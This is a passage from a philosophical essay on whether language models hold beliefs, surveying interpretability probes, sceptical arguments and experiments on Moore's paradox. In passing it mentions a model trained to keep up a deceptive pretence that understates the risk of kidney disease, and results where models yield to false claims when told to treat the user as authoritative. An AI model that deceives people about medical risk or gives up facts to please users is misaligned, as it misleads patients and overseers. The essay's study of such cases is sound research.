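Models trained on ordinary text provide better evidence of mirroring. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the models' activations for colour words partly reproduce the similarities people see between colours. Researchers have also trained probes to read the coordinates of places from the activations of Meta's Llama 2. Garg found that the letters in the places' names predict much of the variation in the coordinates, since names from the same region resemble each other. Garg also found that the probes recover most of what the letters leave unexplained on a world scale, but do no better than the letters for places within New York City.

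The remaining condition is that the state was selected for the job. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. A state with a job can fail at it, which explains how a representation can be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role as natural selection. Mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in whatever direction reduces prediction errors, but both processes keep what works. An untrained network's activations carry some information about the board, but they don't meet this condition because they haven't been selected for anything.

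Training selected Othello-GPT's states for predicting moves, but the interventions favour the view that they represent the board and not only which moves are legal. The same change to a disc makes different moves legal in different positions, and the model's predictions change accordingly, so no fixed list of moves captures what the state does. Philosophers disagree over a similar question, whether the toad's state means "fly" or just "small, dark, moving thing".

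Othello-GPT therefore has states that carry information about the board and help to cause its predictions, and training selected them for that role. The evidence that these states mirror the board's structure is thin, and the model's reliance on narrow rules counts against its meeting Fodor's further requirement. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, so the inner board is not unique to Othello-GPT.

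### Looking for a mark of truth

A system can represent a board without believing anything about it. A player who imagines or hopes for a disc on D3 also represents the disc there. People treat belief, imagination and hope differently, but Othello-GPT uses its board representation only to find legal moves. A language model that processes the sentence "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" must represent Barcelona and Spain in some way, whether or not it takes the sentence to be true. To find a model's beliefs, researchers have looked for something in its activations that marks statements as true or false and affects what the model writes next.

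Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell made an early attempt in 2023. They collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, then trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with fairly good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a larger model and tested them on statements containing "not". Probes that had classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements correctly were right on only 37 to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe unaffected by the "not" would have scored about 18%, since it would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. After extra training that included negated statements about companies, the probes' accuracy still reached only 53 to 60%.

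Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. Their probe gives one number to a statement, p₊, and another to its negation, p₋, and training minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as credences in a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Neither term depends on which statements are true, so a probe that gave 1 to every falsehood and 0 to every truth would score perfectly, as would one that detected what most Westerners believe. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed to generalise in basic ways.

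Later probes have handled negation better, including those of Poulis and colleagues in the middle layers. Garg compared some influential probes with classifiers that used only the wording of the statements. On sentences comparing two numbers, the wording-based classifiers were at least 97% accurate, so the probes' success there is very little evidence that they detect truth. But when both were trained on these comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording-based classifiers were 49% accurate and the probes 97%, so the probes had found something that true statements on very different subjects share.

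### Four criteria for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) drew on the failures to propose four criteria for treating an inner state as a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: The state should mostly be right where the model ought to have true beliefs. Researchers can test this on settled facts. A probe fails if it classes half of all true statements about capitals as false while the model answers questions about capitals correctly.
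- Coherence: The readings should fit together logically, and rewording a statement should not change them. A probe fails if it gives 0.9 to "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and 0.4 to "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", because the two should add up to 1. The test works even where nobody knows the answer, as with whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.
- Uniformity: The same way of reading the state should work across subjects. Researchers can train a probe on cities and test it on plants. It fails if the direction that marks true statements about cities marks false ones about plants.
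- Use: The model should rely on the state to produce its output, which researchers can test by steering. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should start to recommend something else. A probe fails if it reads the truth from activations that make no difference to the advice.

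No criterion is enough without the others. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy, but many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth on any list of settled facts. Burns and colleagues relied on coherence, which many properties besides truth satisfy.

Two of the criteria, accuracy and uniformity, are partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy over reasonableness because it is easier to test and does more to explain a model's success, but they acknowledge that reasonableness might be the better philosophical requirement. Someone raised on false maps, for example, has plenty of beliefs about geography, most of them wrong but reasonable given the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein also call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that recorded truth differently for every subject might still track the truth, but researchers could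 not read its beliefs on a new subject.

Use is hard to test because a belief's effects depend on the rest of the system. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but the same belief leads them to write opposite things. Researchers need some idea of what the model is trying to do before they can say what an intervention should change, and for most tasks they have only a rough idea.

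Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the activations of whole layers and of single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within the attention mechanism. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Single heads gave the most encouraging results.

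People also hold inconsistent beliefs, so moderate coherence does not rule out belief. Where the inconsistencies lie matters more. If the readings go wrong only for long, complicated sentences, the model may have trouble working out what follows from what. The probe is probably still detecting something other than truth if the readings go wrong for a statement and its plain negation. The finding on uniformity also needs care, because a probe trained on many subjects will favour whatever direction they share. Such a direction evidently exists, but the model may use others as well. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite work that found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

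### Paris or New York

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, focus on what guides a model's answer rather than on what is true. They define a belief as any representation of a concept that emerges in the model's activations in response to an input. If a model reads that the capital of France is New York and then has to name the capital, its representations of Paris and New York are competing beliefs.

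They measured how strongly each one figures in the model's reasoning. At each step, they copied the activations from a layer into a separate run of the same model, where they replaced those for "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that layer and step scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The belief dominance of Paris is the average score:

BD(Paris) = (1/NL) · Σᵢ Σₗ ψᵢₗ

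Here N is the number of steps, L is the number of layers, and ψᵢₗ is the score for step i and layer l. Subtracting the dominance of New York from that of Paris gives a number that is positive when Paris has the higher dominance. The table shows the median difference over 300 factual questions for two models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In the table, Paris stands for the true answer to each question and New York for the false one.

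| What came before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

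Mentioning New York shifted the balance slightly, and asserting that it was the capital shifted it much more. An encyclopedia shifted it further than a Reddit post did. The balance also tended to match the final answer.

To test whether dominance affected the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took activations that encoded the losing candidate and added them at intervals while the model reasoned. They then compared the scores the model gave to the answers "Paris" and "New York". The other task was to say what a pronoun refers to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen". The gap between the two scores moved the intended way in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases, against 50% by chance, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the push. Many of these shifts may have left the answer unchanged, though the researchers report that the intervention could also flip answers.

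An obvious objection to this definition is that it counts whatever guides an answer as a belief, whether or not the model takes it to be true. An actor playing a New Yorker with an inflated view of the city would have New York in mind when naming the capital of France, but would still know that it is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that a belief in their sense need not be something the model holds true. They chose the definition because studies of truth in models struggle to separate what is actually true from what the model represents as true. They also argue that the definition doesn't make their result circular, because a representation could guide the next few words without systematically affecting the final decision. This answers the circularity objection but doesn't settle whether the states are beliefs.

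Their own results strengthen the objection. In both models, the false answer gained most from the instruction to treat the user as authoritative, which is an order rather than evidence about France. In the pronoun task, an instruction to contradict logical consistency shifted the balance towards the silly reading. A person given that order might say that the flower wanted pollen but would not come to believe it. However, the states also responded more to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous post, as beliefs should. The measure probably picks up belief together with obedience and playing along. Applying a truth probe to the same prompts could help separate them by showing whether the probe still favours Paris when the model answers "New York". Experiments that probe models during role-play take a similar approach.

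### Whether inner findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that the usual probes and interventions cannot identify a belief without a good deal of behavioural evidence. They borrow a distinction between belief and acceptance from Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention also inspired belief-desire-intention agents. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. A woman changing trains in Madrid may plan as if her first train will be late, because missing the connection would be expensive, yet decline to bet that it will be. People accept different things as the stakes change, but their beliefs should change only with the evidence.

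An accepted proposition also guides behaviour, fits with other accepted propositions and can concern any subject, so acceptance could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. It could also meet the accuracy criterion if the model mostly accepted truths. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must observe a model across many contexts, varying the evidence and the stakes, before they can say which attitude they have found.

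They support this with a case from neuroscience. Certain fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. To study how the fish avoid interfering with one another's fields, researchers applied electrical signals across the whole body. Others later watched the fish hunt, which showed that prey produce much more localised signals, while the broad ones come mainly from other fish. Experiments with localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed. The researchers needed to know what the fish were doing before they could tell what to look for inside them.

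Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 reasons for looking inside language models suggest a reply. They argued that the models offer little behavioural evidence of belief, since they only produce text and have no use for the money in a bet. We usually have to learn what people believe from their behaviour, but with a language model, researchers can read and alter every activation and restart from the same state as often as they like. The argument about behavioural evidence is now much weaker because, as Friedman and Duede note, current systems search the web, write code and send e-mails, which gives observers far more behaviour to study. Access to the activations is still an advantage, and it matters most when a model keeps up a consistent pretence, like the one trained to understate the risk of kidney disease.

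The two sides are fairly close. Friedman and Duede think interpretability research is worth pursuing, though not as the largest part of an account of machine belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use already requires changes in behaviour. An experiment could also combine the approaches. In Smolin and Wilder's prompts about kidney disease, the facts about a patient stay the same while the cost of a missed diagnosis rises. If a probe's reading for "this patient has kidney disease" rose with that cost, the internal state it measures would look like acceptance. If the reading stayed the same while the model's decision changed, but did change when the patient's blood pressure history was different, the state would look much more like belief.

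## Arguments that machines cannot really believe

A sceptic can accept every result about predicting models' answers and reading their activations, and still deny that a machine believes anything. If belief requires consciousness, for instance, a better probe of a model's activations won't show that the model has beliefs. Such arguments start from something that believers have and machines supposedly lack, and the best known is decades older than ChatGPT.

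### The Chinese room

In his 1980 article rejecting the idea that thermostats have beliefs, John Searle imagined sitting in a closed room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He reads no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the book to find out which characters to pass back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands neither the questions nor his replies. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding Chinese.

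Searle later reduced the argument to three premises:

1. Programs work on symbols purely by their form.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Working on symbols by their form is not enough to give them a meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. A belief has to be about something, such as Madrid, so a machine with nothing but a program would have no beliefs. The argument also applies to language models, although nobody wrote their rules, because Searle could in principle do their arithmetic by hand, even if a single token from a model with a trillion weights would take him more than 300,000 years at ten seconds per multiplication.

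The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and if anything in the room does, it is the whole system of man, book and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. But his report, in English, that he doesn't understand may be poor evidence about whether the system he is running does. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Spain, he would write the characters for Madrid without knowing that the question was about Spain. Defenders of the reply conclude that his head would contain two sets of beliefs.

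The argument depends on the premise that manipulating symbols by their form cannot give them meaning. The room supports this premise only if we trust our impression that nothing in the room understands. Paul and Patricia Churchland showed in 1990 how such an impression can mislead. Someone who doubts that light consists of electromagnetic waves could move a magnet around in a dark room and see no light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. Watching a man who needs 300,000 years to produce each token may be a similarly bad test of what symbol manipulation can do.

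The premise could still be true. On most of the theories of representation that Goldstein and Levinstein survey, an inner state gets its content partly from its causal connections to things outside the system, or from a history of selection. An actual machine may have both, though a program considered on its own has neither. So even if Searle is right about programs, whether machines can believe is still an open question.

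### Words without contact with the world

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols could get a meaning of their own, rather than one we read into them. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one set of characters to another and never reach the things they stand for. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position. If a symbol means something to a system only when the system can connect it to what it stands for, then "Madrid" means nothing to the model, and no state the model builds from such symbols can be a belief about Madrid.

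Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict their messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not respond sensibly, because it has only had access to the form of the messages.

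Goldstein and Levinstein reply that contact with the world can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes a model's activations, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A representation also doesn't always have to be caused by what it represents. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, but the storm doesn't cause the reading; a drop in air pressure causes both. People depend on long causal chains too. Everything anyone now believes about Philip II has come through documents, pictures and other remains.

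They have no firm view about the octopus. It might work out what lies behind the messages, as physicists work out the properties of particles they cannot see. There is some evidence that networks can do this. In a 2024 experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how likely each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. The processes were small and artificial, so the experiment shows that networks can learn about hidden states, but not what a chatbot has learned about real objects such as catapults.

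An experiment with GPT-3, which had been trained only on text, comes closer to the original problem. Researchers gave the model the names of a few reddish colours and the amounts of red, green and blue light in each. GPT-3 could then also match the names of blues to their values. It had already learned the relations between colours from text, and a few examples were enough to connect the whole arrangement to numbers that describe light.

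Some philosophers use Saul Kripke's theory of names to argue that a model's words have meaning. On this theory, a name refers to whatever it was first given to, and people who pick up the name from others refer to the same thing, even if they have hardly any true beliefs about it. A model could pick up names this way from its training text. However, Kripke also required speakers to intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. In any case, meaningful output is not enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically. The sentences may well mean something, but they don't tell us what the reader believes.

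To count as beliefs, a machine's inner states must also have content. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo that post-training could provide it. Because post-training rewards factual accuracy, it may give some states the function of carrying information about the world. If this is right, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine's states to have content.

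Many current models take images as well as text, so the premise that the system receives only text is false for them. In 2023, Google connected one such model, PaLM-E, to a robot arm that could fetch a bag of crisps on request. The more important premise is that meaning requires direct contact, and the examples of barometers and Philip II both count against it.

Part of the worry remains, though. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a system's states can be about the world even if the system can't find and repair new mistakes. If a calibrated instrument reports "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", standard samples, logs and later tests can expose an error. If a text-only model writes the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, the sentence means the same, but the model has no access to the sample that could expose an error.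 If the Spanish government moved to Seville, a model without a search tool would keep answering "Madrid" until somebody told it about the move. Perception normally produces and corrects beliefs, and a model without tools has only a weak substitute. Reynolds attributes the ability to correct mistakes to the model, tools, records and reviewers together, so developers can add it without changing the model's weights.

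### Only predicting the next word

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues named the most popular objection in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to probability, without regard to meaning. Murray Shanahan made a related point in *Talking about Large Language Models*. When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he argues, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a huge body of human text. The model can answer "Neil Armstrong" without having any beliefs about the Moon.

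The argument has three steps: developers train a language model only to predict the next token, a system trained only to predict tokens does nothing else, and predicting tokens doesn't require beliefs. Millière and Buckner call the second step the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people can also do geometry. Some grasp of physics helps in predicting the next word of a physics textbook, so the training objective may itself favour models that represent what the text is about. The first step is also out of date for chatbots, since post-training optimises them for other things.

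Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, discuss a more general sceptic, who says that a model is "just" some simple kind of thing. One could equally say that a person is "just" a collection of cells, and such descriptions may be true without ruling out belief.

The evidence also goes against the middle step. Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only to predict moves, came to represent the board. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku which found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, features for the rhyming word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word. The model still produced one token at a time, but it chose tokens partly to reach a word several places ahead. Many of the same features were active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese, which is hard to explain if the model has only learned which words follow which.

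Facts about training and architecture are relevant. Mathematicians can prove that a transformer cannot solve some problems unless its designers modify it or let it write out intermediate steps. Millière and Buckner note that models which solved advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, presumably because the standard version appeared so often in their training data. People have a milder form of this weakness, and more readily accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. But researchers found these failures by testing trained models, and would not have found them from the training objective alone.

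Shanahan also had a better argument, based on what a bare model can do rather than how it was trained. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, we may speak of the knowledge a bare model encodes, as we do with an encyclopedia, but computing probabilities for the next word is too narrow a range of behaviour for talk of beliefs to make sense. This is plausible, but chatbots are not bare models. They hold conversations, and many look things up, run programs and change their answers when a test fails. Shanahan's argument is a reason to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, and it gets weaker as the system becomes able to do more.

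### Belief without consciousness

Searle holds that a mental state must at least be able to become conscious. If belief requires consciousness, and machines are not conscious, then machines have no beliefs.

Schwitzgebel is sympathetic to the first premise. If someone acted in every way as though plaid dungarees were hideous but felt a secret delight whenever a pair came into view, most people would hesitate to say that this person believes the dungarees are hideous. We also want to know what our friends silently think of a new boyfriend's clothes, not just what they will say. A concept of belief that ignored experience would leave out part of what we care about.

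Most scientists currently accept the second premise. Schwitzgebel expects that agreement to break down, perhaps soon, and expects no new consensus for a long time, because the theories that might settle the matter rest on assumptions their opponents reject. People would then have to talk about what machines know and think without knowing whether the machines are conscious.

He proposed belief*, the substitute that leaves consciousness out, for this situation. For example, a nursing robot might leave a patient's pills in the second drawer, and somebody might move them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty, and asks whether anyone has moved them. Saying that the robot believed* the pills were there is natural and useful. David Chalmers has proposed a similar notion, quasi-belief, which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as that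 of a believer. This is close to Dennett's account of belief, except that Chalmers does not claim that quasi-belief is real belief. Belief* and quasi-belief are both versions of functional belief, so people who disagree about machine consciousness can all use them.

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon say robots "believe" things without qualifying the word. The meaning of "believe" will shift, and asking whether robots "really" believe will seem like a philosopher's quibble. He may be right about how language will change, but a change in the word's meaning would not show that robots had beliefs in the old sense.

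The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko doubts that the old sense of belief captures any deep fact. As Schwitzgebel describes it, Posłajko's 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs* argues that the ordinary concept of belief presupposes stored inner states that cause what people do. If no such states exist as a natural kind, the concept is misleading and needs revision, although it can still be true and useful to say that somebody believes something. Posłajko barely mentions machines, but Schwitzgebel concludes that on this view we could extend the concept to them if this proved convenient, though human beliefs would then be no more robustly real than a machine's.

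The argument depends mainly on the premise that belief requires consciousness, and much of the disagreement about that premise is over which concept to call "belief". Whether machines are conscious is a factual question, and it also matters for other questions, such as whether a machine can suffer.

### Knowing that a belief can be false

Davidson held that believers must grasp the difference between true and false beliefs, and he supported this with an argument about surprise. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties it, and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson argued that to be surprised, the man has to notice a contrast between what he believed and how things turned out, so he must have the concept of a belief. A creature without this concept could be startled but could not discover that it had been wrong, and Davidson thought that a creature that could not discover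 this had no beliefs. He also thought that only creatures that communicate in a language could have the concept.

Unlike the other objections, this one allows that a machine could have beliefs. Language models obviously handle language in some sense, and researchers can test whether they handle the concept of belief.

Psychologists developed such a test for children in the 1980s. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Children under about four usually say the box, though some studies that track infants' gaze suggest they understand earlier. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of such tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. Tomer Ullman found that an earlier model failed after trivial changes, such as making the container transparent so that the character could see inside. Those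 models are now old, and the dispute mainly showed how easily a model can answer correctly because the story is familiar, without working out what the character believes.

*Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it, along the lines of "I believe that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Do I believe that Barcelona is the capital of Spain?" The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. When a third person held the false belief, the newer models were right 95% of the time, so they evidently could represent somebody as having a false belief. They may have done so much worse when the user held the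 false belief because post-training rewards models for correcting users' mistakes.

In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tried a subtler test, based on a puzzle that G. E. Moore described in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, which the second half of the sentence then denies. To see what is wrong with the sentence, a listener has to connect what people say with what they believe.

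The researchers gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models sentences that a woman called Robin had supposedly uttered sincerely, and asked whether the sentences made sense. They built the sentences from 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed". Overall, the models most often accepted sentences like "The side gate is closed, but that's okay", followed by "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and then the contradiction "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". People rank such sentences in the same order. Rewording the second half made little difference for most models, so those models had not just memorised a string of words.

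Zheng and colleagues then put the same sentence in a different situation. Robin is now a pupil whose teacher has asked her to read out a line from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads out that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it. This is sensible, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. The models accepted the sentence more often than when Robin asserted it, by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of the harmless sentence about the gate rose much less, by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. The new situation also had little effect on "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half was not on the worksheet.

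So the models were sensitive to whether Robin was making an assertion. The last part of the study tested whether this sensitivity came from thinking about her. The researchers described 12 situations Robin might be in. In one, she has good evidence for something but believes the opposite, like a visitor who has read the safety reports on a glass walkway and still expects it to collapse. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given what she had said. If a listener works out what Robin means by considering what she would say, the two sets of ratings should match.

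Most of the models were inconsistent. Many ruled out the Moorean sentence for the visitor on the walkway when asked what she would say, then named her situation as a possible explanation when they heard the sentence. With reasoning on, models hearing the sentence wrongly allowed 27 to 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. They allowed fewer with reasoning off. In the reading experiments, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and applied a remembered rule. They add that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models might do better.

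This doesn't show that the models lack the concept of belief. A philosophy student who has just read Moore might also answer from a remembered rule. The student would still have to know that reading aloud doesn't express a belief to apply the rule correctly to a pupil with a worksheet. But Davidson required believers to apply the distinction to themselves and to be able to find that they were wrong. Judgements about Robin are only indirect evidence that the models can do this.

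Davidson's requirement that a believer have the concept of belief is the weakest part of his argument. If it were correct, a three-year-old who fails the test with Sally's marble might not believe that her own shoes are under the bed. A toddler who looks for a toy in a basket, finds the basket empty and tries the cupboard seems to have changed her mind about the toy without thinking about minds. A believer plausibly has to be able to correct its beliefs, but it can do that without having a concept of belief.

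### Answers, actions and make-believe

None of the five arguments shows that machines cannot believe, but their failure does not show that any machine does. Cappelen and Dever argue directly that some do. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They argue that answering a question normally involves knowing something, that knowing involves believing, and that acting involves intending. On their view, anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions cannot reasonably deny that it has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. They conclude that it is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", though they leave consciousness out of their argument.

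One advantage of the approach is that it doesn't depend on a disputed theory of representation. Its weak point is the opening observation that chatbots answer questions. A telephone speaking clock also tells callers the time when they want to know it, and nobody infers that it has beliefs. A sceptic can say that chatbots "answer" only in this weaker sense. If answering in the full sense requires beliefs, we need an independent reason to think that ChatGPT does it. The wide range of its answers is such a reason, but using it means relying again on the evidence about behaviour and inner states.

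Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think that language models represent the world and that the usual sceptical arguments fail, but they leave open whether models act in the way that belief and desire require. They see some promising signs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents now provide much richer examples. They break a large task into parts, write the code, run tests and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe this by saying what the agent believes about the program and what it is trying to achieve.

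However, users set the agents' goals, each session traditionally starts without memories of the last, and post-training may produce a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of aims. The objection about goals seems the least serious, since employees also pursue goals set by others. The objection about memory is weakening because some coding agents now keep project notes between sessions. It is harder to say whether the agents have a coherent set of aims, and the case that they have desires is weakest on this point.

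Another possibility is that people who speak of chatbots answering or wanting things are playing a game. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposed that users make believe that they are talking to someone. This view avoids both crediting chatbots with extraordinary abilities and treating millions of users as deluded. It draws on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which real objects, called props, guide what players imagine. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) explains that players may be interested in either the story or the props. Children who use the living-room furniture as props mostly care about the story. Someone who picks out Orion in the night sky is interested in the stars, and imagines a hunter to find them. Chatbot users would be more like the stargazer, because they imagine a knowledgeable speaker in order to make use of the text.

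Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches the same conclusion by treating language models as models in the scientific sense, like a map or the equations for a pendulum. In Ruyant's view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and its makers decide what counts as appropriate. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is an imaginary text of this kind, and only the user's imagination connects it to the world. Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that the output represents the world directly: tokens are often meaningless fragments of words, the training data are texts rather than observations of the world, and the makers themselves call the systems models of language.

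These reasons are not very strong. The letters of the alphabet are meaningless too, but people use them to write about Madrid. What developers call a system doesn't determine what it does. The point about training data repeats the grounding objection, which applies less and less as developers train models on images and on the results of running code. Ruyant restricts a similar claim about other machine-learning systems to those that learn without direct input from the world. He also accepts that a generated text becomes a real e-mail or program once a person adopts it. As Reynolds points out, the same words can then be right within the game and false about the world.

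Make-believe may well describe how many people treat chatbots, but it is an account of the users and the text, and a prop in a game can have states of its own. For example, a dog may really be hungry while two children pretend it is a hungry wolf.

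## Whose belief it is, and how stable

Suppose two people use the same chatbot. One pastes in a credible news report, more recent than the model's training data, that the Spanish government has moved to Seville. The other pastes in an equally credible report that parliament has rejected the move. When they ask for the capital of Spain, the chatbot tells the first "Seville" and the second "Madrid". If both answers express beliefs, then either one believer contradicts itself or there are two believers. This question hardly arises with people, because each human body normally has one set of beliefs, but it arises with chatbots because one set of weights can serve millions of conversations at once.

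### Models, machines and conversations

The simplest candidate for the believer is the model itself, the network with its fixed weights. If so, it would believe both that Madrid is the capital and that Seville is. Chalmers rejects this candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), and Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). A model is an abstract mathematical function that need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas a believer should. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs would fit it.

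The hardware is no better a candidate for the holder of the belief. Providers often spread one conversation over several machines, sometimes in different cities. Each machine also handles many conversations at once, so it may be writing "Seville" for one user and "Madrid" for another.

A more promising candidate is the instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison of the instance to a shopping cart on a retailer's website. Many servers may maintain the cart, but the customer can still add things and find them there later. On this view, the two conversations about Spain involve two believers, and neither believer contradicts itself.

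Chalmers prefers a variant because some services switch models mid-conversation, for example by passing a hard question to a slower reasoning model. He identifies the believer with a thread, a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. He credits threads only with quasi-beliefs, and leaves open whether these are real beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes him calling quasi-beliefs "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them.

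The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nobody is there throughout a conversation. Each step is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, and only the transcript connects them. He compares the user to a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment. Each doctor reads the notes, but they are still different doctors. Keeling and Street reply, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), that successive runs of the same model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions.

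Keeling and Street also propose a different believer, the character that the user seems to be talking to. In their view, it exists in the exchange between the user and the model, not inside the model. They consider it real in Dennett's sense, because crediting it with beliefs predicts the conversation much more efficiently than describing the machinery does. It could therefore survive a change of model. In one of their own examples, two friends play Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard. The characters' beliefs help to predict the game, but the friends' own beliefs predict it better, so there are only two minds at the table. A sceptic could say that the language model is likewise the player and the character only its role. Keeling and Street reject this, but their case requires that the character's beliefs predict more than the model's do. It also depends on interpretationism, which they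 don't try to prove.

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by pointing out that the network stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation, which attention uses when processing later tokens. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token uses 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention, such as the rhyming word that Claude selects before it writes a line of verse.

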